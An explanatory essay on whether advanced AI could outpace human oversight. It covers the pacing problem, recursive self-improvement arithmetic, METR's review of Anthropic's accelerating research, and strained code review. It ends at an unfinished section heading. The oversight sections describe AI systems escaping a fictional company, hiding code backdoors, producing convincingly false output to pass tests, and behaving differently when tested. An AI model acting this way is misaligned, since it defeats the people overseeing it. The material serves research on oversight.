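# Whether Advanced AI Could Outpace Human Management, and Whether Its Risks Slow or Speed Its Development

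## What it would mean for AI to outpace human management

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming and research. A handful of companies, known as *frontier developers*, train the most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the abilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

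One question is whether AI systems could improve faster than developers, governments and societies learn to manage them. Another is whether seeing the danger would slow development or speed it up. People may slow down through restraint, law and public opposition, or they may hurry because a rival is hurrying or because delay has its own drawbacks.

### Who does the managing

Management here has four layers. The innermost is technical control of a single system, which requires both *alignment* (making the system pursue what its developers and users intend) and *oversight* (people checking and correcting what it does, with or without help from other AI systems). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that technical control may get harder as systems improve, since a more capable system can better exploit weaknesses in a test, for example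 by producing false but convincing output.

Managing AI also depends on people in the developer's own organisation, who decide who may use a model, how to guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and when to hold back. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to leave time for work on security and alignment.

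Governments manage AI through statutes, regulators and treaties, but their rules can become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some current rules base a model's obligations on the amount of computing power used to train it. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by using more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

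The outermost layer is the wider society. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, the political commentator Ian Bremmer says that corporations, schools and families, as well as governments, are struggling to keep up. This is an observer's impression, and nobody has a good measure of it.

Success in one layer does not make up for failure in another. A law that requires a safety test will not work if nobody knows how to build the test. And a perfectly obedient system could still change the labour market faster than people can retrain.

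### Two quantities that move

The *capability frontier* is the capability level of the most capable AI system in existence. The *safety threshold* is the highest level of capability that current knowledge and institutions can manage without serious danger. Both can rise. AI *outpaces* human management when the frontier rises faster than the threshold and either passes it or moves further above it. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something like a moving threshold. He called for limits on how smart AI may get relative to people, which could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

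Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every 4 months and the capacity to check it doubles every 12. In two years, capability would grow 64-fold and checking capacity fourfold, so the ratio of capability to checking capacity would grow 16-fold.

That does not yet show that the frontier has passed the threshold, because the timing depends on the initial margin. If developers began with twenty times the checking capacity they needed, the margin would last about 26 months. If they began with two thousand times, it would last about five and a half years. At these rates, making the initial margin a hundred times larger adds only forty months, so the growth rates matter far more than the initial margin.

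By the same arithmetic, pacing and a pause would affect the ratio differently. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, while a *pause* is a temporary stop to training, testing or release. If pacing stretched capability's doubling time to 12 months, the ratio would stay level for as long as the pacing lasted. A six-month pause in capability growth would cut the ratio by about 30 percent, but three months of growth at the old speed would then cancel that reduction unless people had used the pause to get better at checking. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to work on safeguards.

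The example assumes that somebody can measure both capability and the capacity to check it. One candidate measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Such a length can meaningfully double. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks (standard tests), is less suited to this because twice the score would not mean twice the ability. Checking has no measure as clear as the time horizon. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that lacked it in one setting may show it in a slightly different one. It is therefore hard to say what doubling the capacity to check would mean.

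The example also assumes that checking must grow in step with capability. Some safeguards may work across a wide range of ability, in which case the sixteenfold gap overstates the problem. But if more capable systems are also better at getting past tests, checking may have to grow faster than capability, and the problem would be worse than the sixteenfold figure suggests.

### From Wiener to the pacing problem

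The worry is much older than today's models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task, too late to prevent harm. He therefore wanted understanding to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance. One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output. The owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. With a machine that handles data faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also cited existing checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had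 programmed them.

The danger Wiener described came from how fast a machine runs. The statistician I. J. Good added a reason why machines might also *improve* fast. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that people could use a capable enough machine to design a better one, and predicted an "explosion" from that point on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. This is now called *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It matters to the comparison of rates because how fast the frontier moves would no longer depend on how fast people work, while how fast the threshold moves still might.

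Neither argument covers institutions in much depth. David Collingridge addressed them in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with the car as his example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harm was clear, too much else depended on the car. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. He recommended favouring *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily.

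Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with corrigibility as a remedy. Corrigibility costs money, and early in a technology's development nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for, because that also requires prediction. He added that when time is short, as it was in the race to the moon, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable or more so, an argument that a developer in a hurry today could also make.

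Societies have managed risky technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts air pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power among the risks that industrial democracies have managed well. Regulators often acted late (millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up), but they did catch up. The article counts this as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Control was also easier in the successful cases because they involved either a familiar physical mechanism of harm or a small number of tightly run facilities. The article places AI among the technologies that are harder to control because they are so diffuse and weakly defined that a rule easily misses its target. That seems right for the use of AI models, but frontier training takes place on a few enormously expensive supercomputers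 and looks rather more like nuclear power.

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects evidence for it, including an example from American air-quality law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter of that book, argues that legal mechanisms are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none.

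In 2009 the business writer Larry Downes proposed a law that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes AI in much the same way, with capability growing exponentially and oversight linearly. This comparison is more persuasive than it should be, because an exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, and whether oversight grows linearly is in dispute. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) accepts that the problem is real but argues that societies keep adapting and "muddle through", and that new technology strengthens governments as well as the people who evade them.

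Experts' expectations about AI lean towards Downes's view, though they may prove wrong. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study that surveyed experts on European AI policy over several rounds, most respondents expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade. One dissenter called the claim that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true".

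### The argument from speed

The most explicit version of the case comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, concerns existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity as a whole. It has four steps:

1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
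2. Faster change leaves people less control, because they need time to notice problems while these are small, to prepare, and to understand a situation before they choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human lights.

The argument from speed depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Even if the other three steps hold, the outcome could be tolerable if the systems reliably pursued what people want, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons to doubt that they would. Wiener made this point when he wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

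"Speed" can also mean several things, and AI Impacts distinguishes four. AI systems may act faster than the human activity they replace, which was Wiener's concern. New AI systems may appear faster than earlier technologies of similar impact did, as they would in Good's intelligence explosion. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, unusually quickly. Or society may change faster than before. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, since a model that answers in seconds could belong to a series of models that improves slowly.

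One of the five counterarguments on the same page is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. This seemed safe in July 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to conducting AI research even at the level of a technician, and concluded that there was still plenty of time. By late 2026, NDTV Profit reports, Amodei was describing AI systems that help to develop more powerful models as an emerging fact across the industry, including at his own company. He is a developer talking about his own products, so his account does not establish how large the effect is. But the claim that there is plenty of time can no longer rest on the absence of any evidence.

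Two of the other counterarguments are that the argument would support alarm about a wide range of technologies, so it does little to identify the dangerous ones, and that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. Both weaken confident predictions of extinction, but they do little to weaken the more modest claim that management will fall behind and serious accidents will follow. It is also unclear whether deliberate steering has ever played a large part in the survival of civilisations. If it has not, losing it would matter less than step 4 implies, though past civilisations did not live alongside machines that pursue their own goals.

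The remaining counterargument is that AI may speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new ones. In the worked example, the 12-month doubling time for checking would then shorten too. If it fell to 6 months, the gap after two years would be fourfold instead of sixteenfold, and at 4 months the gap would not widen at all. But Bengio and colleagues argue that before people can rely on more powerful AI-based defences, they must first learn how to make AI systems safe and aligned. Help from AI is therefore most useful where people can easily check it instead of having to take it on trust.

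### Danger as a cause

Speed can make AI dangerous, but the danger also affects how fast AI is developed, and people have disagreed from the start about whether it slows or speeds development. Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Five years earlier, Wiener had called it naive to assume that the faster we rush to use new powers, the better.

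People disagree partly about what kind of danger advanced AI poses. A *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A steady hazard of 1 percent a year gives a nearly 10 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade. *State hazard* comes from having systems of a given capability in use, and *step hazard* comes from moving to more capable ones. Slowing down leaves time to check each step, which helps if most of the danger is step hazard. But if most of it is state hazard, moving slowly through a dangerous period prolongs exposure, so haste can look prudent. Formal theory does not settle the question either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which rival firms may either pause or race when the frontier is already above the safety threshold.

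The public argument divides along similar lines. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, as saying that the field is trying to build systems far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. President Donald Trump stresses that America must win the race with China, and he has signed orders to limit regulation by the states. Altman holds both positions. On the day he called for limits, he also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly to defend against cyber threats.

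## How AI that helps build AI could speed up development

Altman, in calling for limits, assumes that people will have time to set them. How much time they have depends partly on a feedback loop at the frontier developers. Engineers use the current model to write code and run experiments, which lets them do more research. That research produces a more capable model, which then takes over more of the work.

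The first part of the loop is already ordinary practice. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reported in August that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's production software. Models have also become better at judging what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. In April 2026, the company's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

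Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its models take over. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is too high if those models overrate Claude's part. The index measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of development, which would change little if the work Claude leads was never what held researchers up.

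### When progress speeds itself up

Better models add research effort, but each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. A growth law from the economics of innovation, which goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995, puts both effects into one line:

g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, meaning the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power ("compute"). Its growth rate is g, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. They estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

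The exponent λ describes how much more research effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast for the same effort. Progress therefore slows down if research effort stays fixed. Developers have avoided this by adding people and chips every year.

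Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The law becomes g ∝ A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only when λ exceeds β. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. With λ = 0.8, it takes about 15 percent more. These differences look small, but they compound. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

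| λ (with β = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At λ = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That is physically impossible, so the law must fail at some point. The practical question is how much software improves before then.

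I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that even with fully automated research, progress would slow if ideas became harder to find faster than machines became better at finding them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered estimates of these diminishing returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that the feedback from AI improving AI may well be strong enough to overcome them, but their scenario starts with AI systems that can already do all the work of AI research and development.

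### How strong the loop is today

AI currently does only part of the work of building AI. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1. If it does, progress would accelerate even if staff and compute did not grow. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

- The return to research is λ/β. When progress is steady, this equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
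- The response of capability to software is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of A, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling.
- The response of research effort to capability is the number that nobody has measured well. The paper therefore solves for it: each additional index point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it is accurate, the gain is only about 9 percent per index point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, which means that if Anthropic kept its staff and chips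 constant, each doubling of its software would take about a third longer than the one before.

A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. In the same model, with a return to research of 1, a loop of strength s multiplies the growth rate that staff and compute would support on their own by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.5, progress runs twice as fast for as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. At 0.56, it eventually runs 2.3 times as fast. A developer's pace could therefore double while it was still far from an explosion, and increases in s close to 1 would bring far larger gains than equal increases close to 0.

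The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that software triples each year, while the paper lists estimates of up to tenfold. With tenfold growth and the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would clear it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response of research effort to keep rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their tentative conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable given the poor data.

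### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Testing new ideas takes compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If a developer suddenly had a million AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. In the growth law, R would then stop rising in proportion to A, and the loop could stall even if λ were larger than β.

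How badly a shortage of compute would stall the speed-up depends on how far better thinking can replace additional experiments. If AI researchers can get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments, the shortage matters less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Small trials may also be a poor guide, because many software improvements mainly help large models. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a world in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until the developer obtains more chips.

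Experiments also take time. If a project needs four weeks of programming and analysis and four weeks of waiting for a training run, an AI system that makes the first part 12 times as fast cuts the total from eight weeks to a little over four, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if programming and analysis took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results. A legal waiting period before developers may use an AI model to build its successor would deliberately lengthen that delay.

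The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. This pace suggests that Anthropic can put a new model to work on the next one within weeks.

AI will probably also help some parts of development more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress then depends on the process that AI did not improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*. Other improvements have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

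Better models earn more revenue, which developers spend on more chips. This eases the chip shortage that would otherwise stop AI from speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one in which AI improves AI software.

Eth and Davidson considered both fixed compute and long training runs, and judged that these would probably slow a software explosion but not rule it out. Neither their argument nor the case against it is based on observing a developer that has automated its research. The closest evidence of that kind comes from inside Anthropic.

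### What the public trend lines show

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

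A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates, such as Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons therefore cannot show whether progress sped up again over the summer.

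In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, the best score rose by about 16 points a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold annual increase in software and training compute multiplied together. Progress is very fast, but its rate has hardly changed since 2024.

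The 2024 speedup also has another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if AI is not speeding up its own development. The timing fits poorly with recursive self-improvement, because the public trend lines steepened when AI was still of little help to researchers and then kept the same slope as it became much more useful.

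### METR's review of Anthropic

Companies use their best models long before they release them, so public information may be out of date. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR published its conclusions on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of this acceleration to the use of AI, also with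 much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Improvements other than more compute must then have sped up by more than the total. Cunningham and colleagues use industry-wide rates in which software improves threefold and training compute grows four- to fivefold each year. At those rates, software would have to improve about three times as fast as before to raise the combined pace 1.9-fold. Anthropic's own rates may differ, so this estimate is rough.

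If the pace of AI development doubled and stayed there, capability would pull much further ahead of people's capacity to check it. Suppose again that the capacity to check AI doubles every 12 months. If capability doubled every four months, the ratio of capability to checking capacity would grow sixteenfold in two years. If capability doubled every two months, the ratio would grow about a thousandfold.

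Outsiders can check little of this. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both claims may be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for the main finding.

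The redactions also weaken METR's evidence on bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, which bears directly on the objection about scarce compute. But METR is not confident in this view, which changed several times as more data came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

METR gives reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Press coverage gave the second reason too little weight. A company that starts behind its rivals and catches up will show acceleration even if the frontier moves at a constant rate, and the Epoch index shows a roughly constant rate at the frontier. Mowshowitz answers that the change isn't visible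 in the public models. He grants that, from those models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace, but he says the unreleased models rule this out.

### Why a twelvefold gain for one engineer is not a twelvefold gain for the company

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would clear the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five index points above Mythos 5. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a faster engineer does not make the whole company faster by the same factor, for the same reason that 12-fold faster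 programming shortens the eight-week project by less than half.

Other measurements suggest smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring reported a median threefold increase in speed, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. An estimate based on code output is similar. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied more than twice the research output per person if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption about machine-written code, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

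Controlled experiments on such questions become harder to run as AI tools become more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without them. An influential trial by METR staff found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that the study was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so its estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup from AI.

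Developers have sometimes relied on weaker evidence than this. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February 2026 judgment on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Real research is closer than a test with a known answer to the work AI would have to do to speed up its own development. If models keep improving on such tests but not on research, the acceleration could be the *narrow* kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves much more at tasks that are easy to check than at others.

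Naam's reading does not refute METR's, though. It concerns another company, and Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance, with people still in charge. A model that cannot finish a research project alone can still save its users weeks. But assistance can speed up AI development only so far while people remain the slow part, and flat results on whole research tasks would be a reason to expect that limit to hold for a while.

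### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz notes that the same card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, METR gave a figure of about 2.

The two claims conflict less than they appear to because they are about different quantities. METR's 1.9 is the total acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the AI-driven part of the speedup has lasted less than the full year the data cover, and it is early to call it sustained.

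The two estimates were also based on different data. Infobae reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher number because it included newer models Anthropic had not yet released. If the pace is still rising, a later estimate should be higher.

Anthropic and METR disagree about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read the public report alongside a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and argued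 that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to decide what safeguards its models need.

The numbers are consistent with both positions. If AI's share is 80 percent across METR's whole confidence interval, AI alone has multiplied the pace by between 1.4 and 2.4, a range that includes a doubling. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, and Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. That analysis will be more useful if it reports how Anthropic divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues list those shares among the biggest unknowns, and without them nobody outside the company can tell whether the loop's strength is 0.5 or 0.9.

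## Why human oversight may fall behind more capable systems

As AI does more of the work of building AI, people have more to check. They may have too much to read, or find it too hard to judge. Tests may become too easy to measure a model's full abilities, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

### More output than people can read

Software companies have the best data on volume because they record who checks what. A programmer proposes a change to the code as a *pull request*, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers met the goal in the tenth month, and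 by then the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human review also became less detailed, with the share of pull requests that had written comments from reviewers falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

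For every 100 pull requests before the change, 39 got a human review with comments and 11 got no human review. Afterwards there were 310 for every 100 before, of which about 65 got a human review with comments and 99 got no human review. The number of human reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention each, so the remaining pull requests were left to AI tools or approved without comment.

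The usual signs of quality barely changed. The company merged about the same share of pull requests, and engineers did not undo (*revert*) a larger share. The flat merge rate means little, because laxer review would let more code through. The revert rate is better evidence, since engineers should eventually have to remove bad code that gets merged. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it may even mean that AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch. But engineers only revert faults they notice, and they rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so its case is probably more extreme than most.

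Reviewers elsewhere seem just as stretched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, pull requests with traceable AI use received 36 percent as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as all pull requests had in early 2024, and those without it received 46 percent as many. Either reviewers had less time for all code, or much of the code without traceable AI use was also written with AI help.

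Studies of individual pull requests have more mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. But according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones. This is consistent with the drop in comments per line if AI pull requests are longer, as they were at the company He and colleagues studied.

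### Judging a stronger system

More reviewers would not help if they could not tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the name for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works by having AI models play games against each other. One side, the *Guard*, does the overseeing, and the other, *Houdini*, tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do, and the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference:

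p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and Houdini. If the ratings are equal, the Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is about 9 percent.

In every game, each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their theory, a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all. Above that minimum, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability until further ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses.

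They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden player who is eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
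| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Nesting makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard and a Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time, and both of two steps succeed about 58 percent of the time. With four steps, the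 figure drops to 52 percent. Nesting therefore helps when the overseer starts with an advantage, and only up to a point.

The study also found that in every game except Backdoor Code, general ability improved models more as Guards than as Houdinis. If overseers improve as fast as the systems they check, oversight of this kind could get easier over time. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more working backdoors but were no better at hiding them.

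Real oversight differs from these games in several ways. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, whereas a real attacker could spread a fault over many files. But real overseers can restrict a system's access and check its work repeatedly. The percentages apply only to a system that is working against its overseer, and they don't measure how likely that is. The finding that a wider gap makes oversight harder is more trustworthy than any single number in the table.

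Engels and colleagues also show why the pace of new models matters. If oversight of each new generation fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to a half is

t = τ · ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

where τ is the time between generations. With a 1 percent chance of failure and a new generation every four months, that time is 23 years. With a new generation every two months, it is eleven and a half. Faster releases would therefore add to the danger even if developers oversaw each model just as well as before.

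### A proof about all possible programs

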